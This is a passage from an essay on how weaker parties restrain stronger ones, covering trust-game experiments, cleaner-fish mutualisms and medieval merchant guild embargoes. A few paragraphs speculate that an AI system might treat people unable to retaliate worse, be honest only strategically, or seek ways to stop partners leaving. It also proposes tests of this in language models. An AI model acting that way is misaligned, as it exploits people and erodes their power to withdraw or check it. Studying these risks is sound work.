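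Announced punishments reduced effort when they were weak and increased it when they were strong. Unannounced punishments failed to increase effort even when they were strong. Workers showed little sign of spite. The main problem was that employers who could punish offered lower wages, and workers reciprocated by doing less. Many employers also set punishments that still left slacking as the better choice for the worker.

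A villager who gained a weak way to punish the merchant could make the same mistake if she offered him worse terms because she thought she could now enforce them. Neither experiment directly tests her situation, because the players met only once. She can already refuse to trade next season, which in a long relationship is a much stronger sanction than a small fine.

### Stakes, safety and fairness

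The sums in these experiments were small. A second player in Engle-Warnick and Slonim's game could gain 60 cents by cheating, and people in Bone and colleagues' first experiment took home an average of £16.69. Nobody faced a prize worth more than an entire profitable relationship, as the grove would be to the merchant. Good behaviour over such small sums is weak evidence of how the same person would act with a fortune at stake.

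The players were also equals outside the laboratory. They were mostly students, and their power over each other lasted about 90 minutes. In most of these games, chance decided who was strong, and a strong player could easily imagine having been weak. People whose power is permanent, or who believe they have earned it, may feel less need to be fair. Aquino and colleagues acknowledge that having their subjects take both roles could have made them more sympathetic to the other side.

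More importantly for the villager, refusing to trade was usually safe. A first player who kept her 40 cents could not lose them, and Bone and colleagues let players opt out so that strong players could not force weak ones to cooperate. In the resin trade, this would mean that the merchant could not raid a village that refused to sell to him. These experiments therefore show what people do when the weak side has a safe way out. Exploitation was most common in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, which came closest to removing that way out.

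Some of the honesty in these experiments also came from a concern for fairness. The second players who shared in the last round had nothing to gain by it, and neither did the allocators who returned money to investors they would not meet again under the same rules. An AI system may have no such concern. If so, it would treat people who cannot retaliate less well than the experiments suggest, and the players who kept the money once there was no next round are a better guide to its behaviour.

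Researchers can test this by giving language models the same roles. They would need to vary whether the partner can punish the model, whether the partner can refuse to continue, and whether the model is told which round is the last. Observing that a model shares the money would not be enough, because a model trained on human writing might share by imitating people. A model that shared only when its partner could still respond would be honest for strategic reasons, and its honesty would last only as long as it depended on that partner.

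## Mutualisms between species with unequal power

Some of the laboratory players who could have cheated safely were honest anyway, perhaps because they thought cheating was unfair. Biologists can study trade without that complication in mutualisms, which are relationships between two species that benefit both, as when a bee feeds from a flower and pollinates it. Neither partner makes promises or plans for next season. If the stronger one still takes less than it could, either taking more has left it or its ancestors worse off, or it has little use for the rest.

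Biologists distinguish two ways an animal can protect itself from a bad partner. Partner choice means selecting or switching partners, as people did in the market experiments when they dropped a seller of poor goods. Partner control means changing the present partner's behaviour by punishing it or cutting the encounter short. Usage varies, and *Helping in humans and other animals* treats choice as one form of control. This section separates them because an animal with no other partner may still be able to cut an encounter short.

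### A cleaner that prefers to bite

The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a reef fish less than ten centimetres long that eats parasites off other fish, called clients. It keeps to a small territory, its cleaning station, where clients swim up and hold still. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, report that one cleaner may have more than 2,000 encounters a day and eat about 1,200 parasites, reducing the density of parasites on its clients by a factor of four or five.

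However, cleaners would rather eat the mucus that protects a client's skin, which harms the client. In 2002, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter put anaesthetised, parasite-free surgeonfish into aquariums with cleaners, and most of the cleaners scraped at the fish instead of eating the prawns provided. A conscious client usually jolts when a cleaner bites it, so researchers use jolts to estimate how often cleaners cheat, although a few jolts may have other causes.

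About 85 per cent of client species eat plankton or graze, so they cannot eat a cleaner that bites them. Their position with the cleaner is much like the villager's with the merchant.

### The power to end an encounter

In *From parasitism to mutualism*, Johnstone and Bshary (2002) modelled whether a client could protect itself just by leaving, even if it never met the same cleaner again. The cleaner chooses a rate of biting, x, and the client responds by choosing how long to stay, t. With time in suitable units, each gains 1 − e^(−t) from the removal of parasites, a total that grows more slowly as the parasites run out. Biting reduces the client's payoff by xt and increases the cleaner's by cxt, where c measures how tempting it is to bite.

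The client should leave when another moment of cleaning is worth less than the bites that come with it, which happens when e^(−t) = x. A cleaner that bites more therefore loses its client sooner. Its payoff is 1 − x − cx ln x, which is highest when

x = e^(−(1 + 1/c)).

If c is 1, the cleaner bites at a rate of about 0.14 and the client stays for 2 units of time. The cleaner gets 1.14 and the client gets 0.59. The client would get close to 1 from a cleaner that never bit, but it still does much better than it would by staying away.

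A merchant who trades with a villager only once can take everything, but the cleaner can't, because the benefits arrive gradually and the client can leave partway through. This resembles the villager handing over her crop in ten lots, except that cooperation in the model doesn't unravel from the last lot, because the cleaner bites at the same rate throughout. A cleaner that knew the client was about to leave would have nothing to lose by biting harder. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* discusses this prediction for cleaners that rarely meet the same client again, but reports that cooperation rises during encounters.

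Some clients cannot leave when they want to. In a later version of the model, Johnstone and Bshary, in *Mutualism, market effects and partner control*, use a number s, between 0 and 1, for the cleaner's power to prolong the encounter. The client gets away only when its loss from staying another moment exceeds s/(1 − s) times the cleaner's gain. Applying this rule to the single encounter, with c still at 1, gives these results:

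| Cleaner's power, s | Rate of biting | Client's payoff | Cleaner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 1.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | -0.11 | 1.62 |
| 0.4 | 1.51 | -1.11 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 or more | no limit | no limit to its loss | no limit |

The client starts to lose from the encounter when s reaches about 0.28, although it can still escape. From that point the cleaner is a parasite, even though its preferences have not changed. The client can no longer escape once s reaches 1/(1 + c), so a cleaner that gains more from biting needs less power to trap its client.

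Observations on reefs fit this pattern. Bshary and Noë's *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics* reviews work by Roche and colleagues, who found that clients that accelerate slowly and manoeuvre poorly jolted most often. One slow pufferfish species jolted in every encounter with adult cleaners, at almost every touch, which suggests that the cleaners were removing no parasites. These pufferfish avoid adult cleaners but sometimes come within reach by accident.

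A related wrasse, *Labroides bicolor*, roams over a larger area and can follow clients that flee. It causes more jolts than *L. dimidiatus* and has more scales in its stomach. It gives better service in the core of its range, where local clients can seek it out or avoid it. These comparisons are observational, and the species may differ in other ways, but the pattern matches the model's predictions.

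### Clients that fight back

The other 15 per cent or so of client species hunt fish of about the cleaner's size. Cleaners hardly ever bite them. Bshary and Noë's 2003 chapter gives a median of zero jolts per 100 seconds for predatory species, whether or not they could visit another station. Bshary has watched hundreds of cleanings without seeing a predator try to eat the cleaner during one. The threat of being eaten may work so well that predators never need to carry it out, but because bites are so rare, nobody has observed what a predator would do if a cleaner bit it regularly.

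Non-predatory client fish can't eat a cleaner fish that bites them, but those with access to only one cleaning station often chase it. Chasing accounted for more than 60 per cent of their responses and ended the encounter in 95 per cent of 195 observations. When the same client returned, usually a few minutes later, its median rate of jolts was zero, compared with an average of about 5 per 100 seconds. Jolts are sudden body movements that indicate bites.

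A client that chases a cleaner wrasse cannot gain anything by catching it, but the cleaner has to dodge to avoid a blow, so this is not a pure case of a weaker side that can only withdraw. It would match the villager's case more closely if the cleaner behaved well only because its client might leave.

Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, tested fleeing and chasing separately. They fed 24 wild-caught cleaners from plastic plates that each held seven pieces of prawn and seven of a fish-flake mixture. The cleaners much preferred prawn, which made up 91 per cent of the first seven items they ate, so prawn represented mucus and the flakes represented parasites.

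The experimenters divided the cleaners into three groups of eight for six learning trials. One group could eat freely. For another, the experimenters pulled the plate away as soon as a cleaner ate prawn, as if a client had fled. For the third, they used a lever to chase the cleaner with the plate for a second or two. In a final test with a plate that did not react, the cleaners that had eaten freely took only prawn at first. The other two groups ate significantly less prawn than they had before training.

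The fleeing result is more relevant to the villager. The cleaners learned to eat food they liked less because eating the food they preferred ended the meal. The chasing result is harder to interpret because the experimenters also took the plate away from that group after the second piece of prawn, so those cleaners may have responded partly to losing the food.

Cleaners also treat clients that might chase them differently when the two have not met before. Bshary moved some cleaners 200 to 400 metres along the coast and watched how they treated the clients there. With clients that had only one station, the median cleaner did not bite and spent about 80 per cent of encounters stroking the client with its fins. A cleaner cannot feed while stroking. These clients often chased the newcomers for no visible reason. With clients that could visit other stations, encounters were normal from the start.

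The cleaner, which is the stronger party, gives up food at the beginning, and this is almost the reverse of starting small. Bshary and Noë think the residents may be showing the cleaner that they can punish it, before it has a chance to cheat. A villager who can't punish a merchant would have more trouble getting the merchant to make a similar sacrifice at the start.

### A second cleaning station

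Biological market theory treats cooperating organisms as traders and predicts that those with better alternatives get better terms. Johnstone and Bshary's later model combines this idea with the power to leave. When a client ends an encounter, both it and the cleaner have to find new partners. If cleaners are scarce, clients put up with more biting because a new cleaner is hard to find, and cleaners bite more because clients are easy to replace. When clients are scarce enough and biting is not too tempting, cleaners do best by not biting at all.

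In unusual cases, cleaners bite clients without gaining anything directly, because clients are so plentiful that a cleaner wants the current one to make room for the next.

Access to other cleaning stations affects which clients get served first. Some clients, called visitors, range over several stations, while residents have access to only one. When a visitor and a resident arrived together, cleaners attended to the visitor in 65 of 66 cases. They broke off from a resident to serve a visitor 51 times and did the opposite once. A cleaner that ignored a visitor risked losing it as a client. Long-nosed parrotfish that a cleaner had ignored rarely returned to that station for their next inspection, and after a cleaner bit them they went elsewhere about 90 per cent of the time.

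Visitors are usually larger than residents, so cleaners might prefer them because they offer more food. Bshary and Grutter ruled this out in another experiment, using two plates with equal amounts of food. The experimenters removed the "visitor" plate if a cleaner ate from the other plate first, but left the "resident" plate in place until the cleaner had finished. The cleaners soon learned to eat from the visitor plate first, and did so in a median of 80 per cent of the later trials.

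However, a choice of stations does not clearly protect a client from bites, since visitors and harmless residents of similar size jolted about equally often. Adam (2010), in *Competition encourages cooperation*, made a better-controlled comparison within a single species, the ornate butterflyfish, in a lagoon in French Polynesia. Pairs of these fish defend territories that happen to contain different numbers of cleaning stations. Of the 32 territories studied, 8 had no station, 11 had one and 13 had two or more. Observers followed the fish for 43 hours in all. Fish with several stations were slightly larger, so Adam limited the analysis of how cleaners treated clients to fish between 16 and 17 centimetres long.

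Cleaners gave priority to butterflyfish that could switch to another cleaner, but did not cheat them less often. Leaving may still deter cheating, because the clients that could not switch could also swim off or chase the cleaner. Bshary and Noë conclude that chasing, which residents use, restrains cleaners about as well as switching, which visitors use.

A choice of stations also helps only if the client can act on it. Clients of two visitor species jolted about 5 times per 100 seconds when alone and about 20 times when in large schools. Bshary and Noë suggest that a fish in a school stays as long as the others do, even if the cleaner bites it. The figures come from unpublished observations, so this explanation is tentative.

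Visitors also respond to how a cleaner treats others. Waiting clients almost always invited inspection after apparently seeing a peaceful encounter, but did so a median of 15 per cent of the time after seeing a conflict. In the same unpublished data, cleaners bit their current client less when more visitors were watching, but resident onlookers had no significant effect. As in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, a bad record seems to matter little when onlookers cannot choose another partner.

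### When cleaners become scarce

Zegni Triki and colleagues tested the market prediction by removing almost half of the cleaners from a reef. According to the prediction, the remaining cleaners should have been able to bite more and stroke their clients less. They turned more of their attention to visitors, but jolts and stroking did not change. They also did not spend more time cleaning, so clients were cleaned less, and those at stations that had lost cleaners showed signs of anaemia.

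Hunger may explain why the biting did not increase. In *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging*, Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025) found that well-fed cleaners were more cooperative than hungry ones, both in field observations and in three experiments with real clients. Losing a client matters less to a well-fed cleaner, which could lead it to bite more, but the cleaner also gains less from a mouthful of mucus, and the client may still chase it or leave.

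In the experiments with food plates, well-fed cleaners ate more of the food they liked less only when the alternative did not strongly tempt them. When it did, they cheated. A partner that needs less from a trade is therefore not always more dangerous to the weaker side, because the danger also depends on how much that partner wants what it could take by cheating.

Cleaners sometimes restrain each other as well. Adult males and females often clean a large client together. The one that bites gets the mucus, but both lose the client if it leaves, as clients do after about half of all bites. In *Pairs of cooperating cleaner fish provide better service quality than singletons*, Bshary, Grutter and colleagues found that pairs gave better service than single cleaners, even though two cleaners each acting in their own interest could give worse service. On the reef, clients of 12 pairs jolted less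 when both cleaners worked together than expected from the jolt rates for each cleaner alone. In an aquarium experiment with ten pairs, the amount of prawn eaten per flake item almost halved when the cleaners fed together.

The smaller females accounted for most of the improvement. In the aquarium, males usually chased a female that had ended the meal by eating the prawn. A weak client can benefit from this enforcement without taking part in it, because both cleaners lose food when the client leaves.

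### Haggling or cheating

Bshary and Noë disagree about how to interpret a cleaner's bite, and their review sets out each position separately. Noë thinks that biting is part of what the client gives in exchange for cleaning. Each side pushes for better terms, within limits that depend on its alternatives, and a cleaner that bites may just be testing how much the client will tolerate. On this view, the cleaner is no more of a cheat than a merchant who always pays half price to a villager who expects half price.

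Bshary calls any bite of mucus cheating because it benefits the cleaner and harms the client. He argues that without some way to control biting, clients would be hosts of a parasite rather than partners. He also doubts that fish negotiate. A client that swims off after a bite may only be avoiding an unpleasant station, and the cleaner may learn from the lost meal. Biologists cannot yet settle the question because they know too little about how the fish make decisions.

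Both agree that supply and demand cannot explain everything cleaners do. Because predators are dangerous, they get better service than their market value would predict. Clients with plenty of nutritious mucus jolt more often, even if they can switch stations, whereas clients with more parasites jolt less. Being valuable to the stronger side can therefore help or harm the weaker one, because parasites make honest cleaning more worthwhile and nutritious mucus makes cheating more worthwhile.

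### Legumes and gobies

Legumes, such as soybeans, house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with energy. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues replaced the air around soybean nodules with a gas mixture that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria could supply the plant with almost none. The bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half, possibly because the plants reduced the oxygen supply to those nodules.

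This is good evidence that withdrawing a benefit can discipline a partner that cannot reason. But we can learn little from the experiment about how a weak partner could restrain a strong one, because the plant is the stronger partner. It controls the supplies, and the bacteria in a nodule cannot move to another root. The plant also benefits when it stops supporting a nodule that gives it nothing, so its threat is as credible as the villager's when she does not need salt.

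The cleaning gobies of the Caribbean prefer parasites to mucus, so their clients have less cheating to prevent. In *Indo-Pacific parrotfish exert partner choice in interactions with cleanerfish*, Soares, Cardoso and colleagues followed about 30 individuals from each of five parrotfish species that visited wrasses in the Red Sea and seven that visited gobies off Barbados. Clients of the wrasses were more likely to return to the same cleaner after a good encounter than after a bad one, but the quality of the encounter made no difference to clients of the gobies. The gobies also never stroked their clients.

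Gobies mostly eat parasites, but not because their clients keep them in line, so diet alone does not show whether a stronger partner is restraining itself or is simply not tempted to cheat. Telling these apart requires knowing what the stronger partner would do if its clients could not leave, which the experiment with anaesthetised fish showed for wrasses.

Gobies prefer parasites to mucus, but their clients fared no better than those of wrasses. The parrotfish jolted about 20 times per 100 seconds with gobies and 14 with wrasses, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parasites are scarce around Barbados, and Soares and colleagues suggest that gobies may eat mucus when they cannot find enough parasites. A partner whose interests usually match the client's may still harm it when conditions change.

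### Protection that does not depend on foresight

Control over how long an encounter lasts seems to protect harmless clients most. Without it they lose on balance, whereas those with access to only one cleaning station can still do well. A second station gives a client faster service and somewhere to go after a bite, but it is of little use to a pufferfish that cannot get away from the cleaner.

Cooperation is also easier to sustain when the stronger partner cannot take the benefit by force. A cleaner with a fixed station can bite a client that visits but cannot make it visit. Some fungi that trade nutrients with plant roots store nitrogen where the plants cannot reach it. Both arrangements lower the seizure value in the running game, as the villager does when she hides her trees.

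None of this requires the stronger partner to look far ahead. Cleaners can learn what happens after a bite from thousands of encounters a day, and the consequences usually follow within seconds or minutes. They are also unusually good at solving such problems. In a version of the two-plate task, all six adult cleaners learned to eat first from the plate that would otherwise be taken away, while most of the chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys failed to learn this within 100 trials.

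A reasoning agent might face a choice only once, with no earlier losses to learn from. It could still foresee the cost of driving a partner away, which might make it more reliable than a cleaner. But it could also foresee which partners would be unable to leave, or prepare for a time when it no longer needed them. We cannot infer from natural selection which of these an agent would do, because selection acts on the results of past behaviour, not on plans. The record is also biased towards partnerships that lasted, because those in which the weaker species died out left little to observe.

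Cleaner wrasse can weaken a client's power to leave by stroking it, which lowers its stress hormones and can stop it from swimming off. This is the only such technique they have evolved, and clients can still escape. An agent that understood why its partners were able to leave could look for more effective ways to keep them.

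## Merchant guilds and coordinated boycotts

Unlike fish bitten by a cleaner, merchants can persuade one another to avoid a ruler who robs them, and in medieval Europe they sometimes did. Long-distance trade grew rapidly there between about the eleventh and fourteenth centuries, when, as Masten and Prufer (2014) point out, political units were small and fragmented. A merchant abroad could expect little help from home. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. A crowd of English merchants then broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them and took the silver cups from their table.

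Foreign merchants were as vulnerable to a town's ruler as the villager is to the armed merchant who buys her resin. The ruler could attract them by promising protection, but once they arrived with their goods, he could rob them or abandon them to a mob. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued that merchant guilds made such promises believable by organising much larger boycotts than any victim could manage alone.

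### Why one merchant's absence hardly matters

In the model, a ruler taxes the trade that passes through his town and pays to protect the merchants. He can save money by leaving some of them unprotected, which has the same effect as robbing them. The merchants can respond only by staying away. Each additional merchant adds less to the town's trade than the one before, until at the efficient volume, where total trade is greatest, one more would add nothing.

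Suppose a town reaches its efficient volume with 100 merchants, who together do 100,000 pounds of trade a year. If k of them stay away, trade falls by 10k² pounds. The first merchant to leave reduces trade by only 10 pounds, because the others take over nearly all his business. The ruler taxes trade at 10 per cent and spends half the revenue on protection.

If a ruler robs one merchant, he saves 50 pounds. The victim never returns, which costs the ruler half a pound a year. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, all future years together count nine times as much as this one, so the ruler loses only 4.5 pounds in present value and robbing the merchant is clearly worthwhile.

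| Who stays away after he robs one merchant | Ruler's gain now | Ruler's later loss, at a δ of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 50 | 4.5 |
| The victim and two associates | 50 | 40.5 |
| The victim and three associates | 50 | 72 |
| All 100 merchants | 50 | 45,000 |

With only 100 merchants, three loyal associates are enough to protect each merchant. But Greif and colleagues assume that merchants are very numerous and very small. If 10,000 merchants divided the same volume of trade, 34 would have to leave to make robbing one of them unprofitable. This number keeps rising as merchants get smaller, so no fixed-size group of associates can protect every merchant at the efficient volume of trade.

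A general embargo puts the whole trade at risk instead of only its least valuable part. The ruler could gain 5,000 pounds by robbing everyone at once, but he would lose 5,000 every year afterward, so the threat deters him if his discount factor δ is at least one half.

The argument that merchants needed a guild depends on how much a ruler saves by not protecting one of them. Suppose an average merchant accounts for 1,000 pounds of trade, but the last one to arrive adds only 10. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, show that if the ruler saves only the cost of protecting the extra 10 pounds, the victim's own withdrawal is enough to deter him. He would save half a pound and lose 4.5, so the merchants would not need a guild. If he seizes goods, however, he gains the victim's whole cargo, and the merchants do need one. The case for guilds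 is therefore stronger against rulers who stole from merchants than against those who merely failed to protect them.

### How a large group learns of a robbery

An embargo also requires merchants to know when to stop trading. In a close-knit group, letters and gossip may be enough. The Maghribi traders were a network of Jewish merchants around the Mediterranean. Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged them a tariff of 10 per cent instead of the usual 5. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the extra charge. Greif's chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, which restates the guild model, uses this as an example of collective retaliation.

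The Maghribi traders are the standard example of honesty sustained by reputation. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif used the geniza documents, a store of papers from a Cairo synagogue, to argue that the traders kept their overseas agents honest by acting as a coalition. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this, arguing that the traders also relied on courts. Greif replied in 2008 with a paper subtitled "Refuting Edwards and Ogilvie" (listed in the bibliography of P2P Foundation's *Maghribi Traders*). If the traders relied heavily on courts, they are weaker evidence that reputation alone can keep agents honest.

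Cooperation is possible in theory even among strangers who hear nothing about each other. In Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), people keep changing partners and may know only what has happened to them. Each person cooperates until someone cheats him, and then cheats everyone he meets. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, call such rules contagion strategies and trace them to Kandori and to a 1994 paper by Glenn Ellison. If 1,000 people pair off at random each round, one person who starts cheating turns about 98 per cent of them into cheats after 12 rounds. Anyone who values future cooperation may therefore decide not to cheat.

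This is a crude sanction because most of the people it hurts have done nothing wrong. The threat may also be hard to believe, since someone who has just been cheated might prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse of cooperation. Ellison found that if everybody can see the same random event, they can use it to decide when to start cooperating again, so a single mistake need not ruin the community for good.

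Kandori also proved a folk theorem for communities in which each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes with their conduct. Somebody has to keep these labels up to date. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) considers how merchants did this at the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

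In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two honest traders get 1 each and two cheats get 0. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, and the partner loses β. Suppose everyone knows how everyone else behaved in the previous round. A trader who has kept to the rules cheats a partner who broke them last time, and is honest with anyone else. This keeps traders honest, whoever they meet, if the discount factor δ is at least as large as both β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β). If α is 2 and β is 1, a δ of one half is enough.

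In a large community, keeping everyone this well informed would cost too much. Merchants instead took disputes to private judges, who applied a body of commercial custom called the law merchant. A judge could not seize the goods of a trader who had already gone home, but he could keep a record of unpaid judgments. In the model, a trader can bring a complaint only if he asked the judge about his partner's record before they traded. Traders who want the judge's protection therefore have a reason to find out who has cheated, and they can refuse to trade with cheaters. The system works if making enquiries and settling disputes cost little compared with the profits from trade. It can also survive some attempts by a judge to extort bribes from honest traders by threatening to damage their reputations.

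Historians have found less evidence of ostracism than the model might suggest. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, cite Sachs's study of the surviving court rolls from the St Ives fair between 1270 and 1324. Sachs found no evidence that the merchant community at large threatened to ostracise cheats or debtors.

Good records help less against a ruler than against another trader, because a merchant who refuses to visit a major town may give up much of his income.

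### Breaking the embargo

Suppose every merchant hears about a robbery and stops trading. The first one to return would do 1,990 pounds of trade, about twice the usual amount, because he would have the town to himself. He would also be fairly safe, since the ruler would lose far more by driving him away than the ruler could save by robbing him.

Even if the guild can only announce embargoes, there is an equilibrium in which no merchant returns. The ruler robs anyone who comes, because he expects the embargo to continue whatever he does, and merchants who foresee this stay away. Greif and colleagues doubted that a ruler desperate for trade would behave like this. Farrell and Maskin raised a similar objection to punishments that both sides would rather cancel.

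In the running example, a ruler with a δ of 0.9 can credibly promise to protect up to 94 merchants who respond to robbery only as individuals. If 94 merchants break the embargo, his trade falls by 360 pounds a year and his net revenue by 18. He loses 162 pounds in total, which is less than the 200 pounds he gains by robbing four merchants, so the robbery is worthwhile.

The ruler's patience makes the problem worse because merchants have more reason to trust a patient ruler's promises, including those he makes to people who break the embargo. A less patient ruler, with a δ of 0.6, can credibly protect only 50 embargo-breakers, so he loses 1,250 pounds a year, which he values at 1,875 pounds in total. Even an embargo that some merchants break would deter him from robbing up to 37 merchants.

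Guilds could discourage embargo-breaking by threatening their members' income at home. A guild usually had special trading rights in its own town, which an expelled member would lose. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant from Ypres or Douai who defied the guild could not sell, lodge, eat or ship his wool with the others. The authorities in Genoa also investigated suspected violations. In 1343, during a Genoese embargo on Tabriz, in Persia, the merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and took the shortest route home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to defend him before the Genoese board of overseas trade, which acquitted him because he had been ill and carried no merchandise.

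### Embargoes on Bruges, Norway and Tabriz

The main historical evidence in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* concerns the Hansa, an association of German trading towns. Its merchants in Bruges belonged to a local office called a Kontor. In 1280, after repeated mistreatment, they and most of the other foreign merchants moved their business to Aardenburg. They returned after two years of negotiation produced a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans. The chapter attributes this to the Kontor's lack of authority over Germans outside Bruges, who could have traded there during another embargo.

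In 1284, Norwegians plundered a German ship. The German towns stopped exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A chronicler wrote that the resulting famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. Bremen had refused to take part, so the other towns excluded its merchants from every Kontor (foreign trading post).

The Germans left Bruges again in 1307, this time without the other foreigners. They returned in 1309 under an agreement that the town kept, and trade flourished for about fifty years. In 1358 the Hansa declared another embargo and threatened to exclude permanently any town or merchant who broke it. Cologne refused the trading privileges that Bruges offered it, and Bruges came to terms with the Hansa in 1360. Greif and colleagues see these episodes as evidence that the Germans got better treatment as they became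 better able to enforce an embargo.

The embargo on Tabriz went much worse, because it got the city's ruler to negotiate but did not make him keep the agreement. He had confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340, and in 1344 his ambassadors promised to repay them and treat them well in future. The Genoese ended the embargo and hurried back, but were robbed again. Many of them died, and their losses came to 200,000 lire. When a later ruler invited Italian merchants to return, they refused because he could offer only a promise.

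### Expulsion or compensation

Von der Fehr and Harbord doubt that fear of expulsion held the Hansa together. Bremen was the only town expelled for refusing to join an embargo, and its merchants traded successfully outside the Hansa for 74 years, using their own connections in Scandinavia, Flanders and England. They were still outside it when the embargo of 1307 succeeded. When the Prussian towns stayed out of an embargo against Flanders in 1388, the Hansa chose not to expel them.

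Von der Fehr and Harbord argue that guilds could do without such threats if they demanded compensation for the victims, much as the villager can demand restitution before she resumes trade. Suppose the ruler has robbed one merchant and can end the embargo next year by paying about 56 pounds, worth 50 to him today. In the meantime, 94 outsiders offer to trade. If he treats them honestly from then on, he earns about 49,800 pounds in present value. If he takes their taxes without protecting them, then compensates the victim and resumes full trade with the guild, he earns about 54,900. He would therefore cheat the outsiders, who foresee this and stay away. This assumes the guild does not care what happens to embargo-breakers.

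There is good evidence that guilds demanded and received compensation. Bruges paid German merchants 11,100 Flemish pounds in 1392 for goods it had confiscated, and 8,000 in 1438 after the murder of Germans at Sluis. Evidence that rulers robbed embargo-breakers is harder to find. After the embargo of 1358, the Flemish rulers gave extensive privileges to merchants from Kampen and Nuremberg, who had broken it. The Prussian towns also won special concessions in 1388. Compensation may have made disputes easier to settle, but these privileges and concessions contradict the explanation that merchants would not break an embargo because rulers would rob them.

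The Hansa struggled to unite its roughly 200 towns behind embargoes, and many merchants broke them. In 1435 it declared an embargo on England, which Cologne ignored. The grand master of the Teutonic Knights, who ruled Prussia, admitted six large English ships the following spring. Prussia did not support a blockade of the Low Countries in 1438, and Cologne openly defied another in 1451. Towns seem to have joined embargoes mainly when it served their own interests.

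### Protection or monopoly

Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, reject the idea that guilds arose to protect merchants from foreign rulers. Most guilds were local associations with exclusive rights to trade in their own towns, and only a minority had members who traded abroad. In their account, a guild and its own ruler shared monopoly profits. The ruler gave the guild the right to exclude competitors, and in return the guild paid him fixed sums, lent to him on good terms or helped him in war. This suited the ruler because tax collectors kept much of what they raised, whereas merchants could pool their money and pay him in advance.

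Guilds could also make trade more dangerous. Rival Italian guilds fought in Constantinople, Acre and other ports, and local guilds were often responsible for attacks on foreign merchants. Rivalry among guilds weakened boycotts too. By the 1320s, Cyprus had granted privileges to seven foreign guilds, so a ruler who mistreated one could keep trading with the other six. When Pisan merchants boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians went on trading there.

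Greif and colleagues ask why powerful rulers would help foreign merchants organise if guilds existed only to extract better terms. They answer that rulers wanted more trade and needed a way to make their promises believable. Under the monopoly theory, rulers helped because they got a share of the profits. Greif argues in his chapter that guilds' special rights were not true monopolies, because new members could join for a fee, and that the income from those rights gave members a reason to respect embargoes. He also concedes that the Hansa later crushed competing groups of traders.

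The two accounts are partly compatible. Von der Fehr and Harbord point out that a guild strong enough to protect its members could also keep the group small. In the running example, 100 merchants do 1,000 pounds of trade each, while 50 would do 1,500 each. The guild could not safely cut its membership to 50, because the ruler would bring in outsiders until he had 94 merchants, the number he could credibly protect without the guild. But the guild would still prefer fewer merchants than the efficient number, so its power to discipline the ruler may come at the expense of the traders it excludes.

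### Cases that historians know about

A few successful embargoes show that traders could sometimes influence a stronger ruler even when all they could do was withdraw. To find out how often they did, we would also need to count the merchants who were robbed and never organised, but they left fewer treaties and chronicles. The record also omits some successes, because a ruler who feared an embargo may have behaved well without ever facing one.

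The guilds' own contribution is also hard to measure. Genoa's trade with North Africa rose from less than 500 lire a year to 1,057 after a security agreement in 1161, but the agreement also cut customs fees slightly, and the two governments were political allies. Dessí and Ogilvie argue that no direct evidence shows that giving guarantees to guilds, instead of to individual merchants, made trade safer overall. Measuring the guilds' effect would require comparing similar towns with and without them.

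Some of these merchants were less defenceless than the villager. When the ruler of Ceuta confiscated Genoese goods in 1231, the Genoese fleet attacked him. Greif and colleagues argue that attacking distant ports was usually too costly and risky to be a credible threat, but Dessí and Ogilvie give several examples of home governments that used or threatened force. The embargo on Norway also relied on ships to stop smugglers. The boycott of Sicily around 1050 is therefore better evidence than these cases of what refusing to trade can achieve on its own.

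Even there, the traders could keep trading by taking their goods to Tunisia, just as the Germans could by moving from Bruges to Aardenburg. But merchants could not always leave. When the Kontor told German merchants to leave Bruges in 1377–78, the authorities found out, arrested the merchants and confiscated their goods, and the Kontor had to back down.

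## Weaker peoples dealing with raiders and expanding states

Leeson (2007) argues in *Trading with Bandits* that a boycott works when the strong side stays in one place and the weak side can move, as with medieval rulers and the guilds. A German merchant who distrusted Bruges, for example, could usually take his goods elsewhere. But a village cannot move out of a raider's path, and if it refuses to trade, raiders can come back and rob it again.

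Villagers in nineteenth-century west central Africa traded with armed caravans for decades. Native nations in North America signed hundreds of treaties with the United States and still lost almost all of their land.

### Caravans and villages in west central Africa

Leeson's case is the region around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers in the second half of the nineteenth century, before European states controlled it. Middlemen travelling in caravans took ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from villagers to Portuguese-speaking settlers on the Angolan coast, and brought back cloth, tobacco, gin and guns. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, and the largest had thousands. Most villages had no defences, and they had few guns because guns reached them only through the caravans. A caravan could pick a weak village, rob it and leave before anyone caught up.

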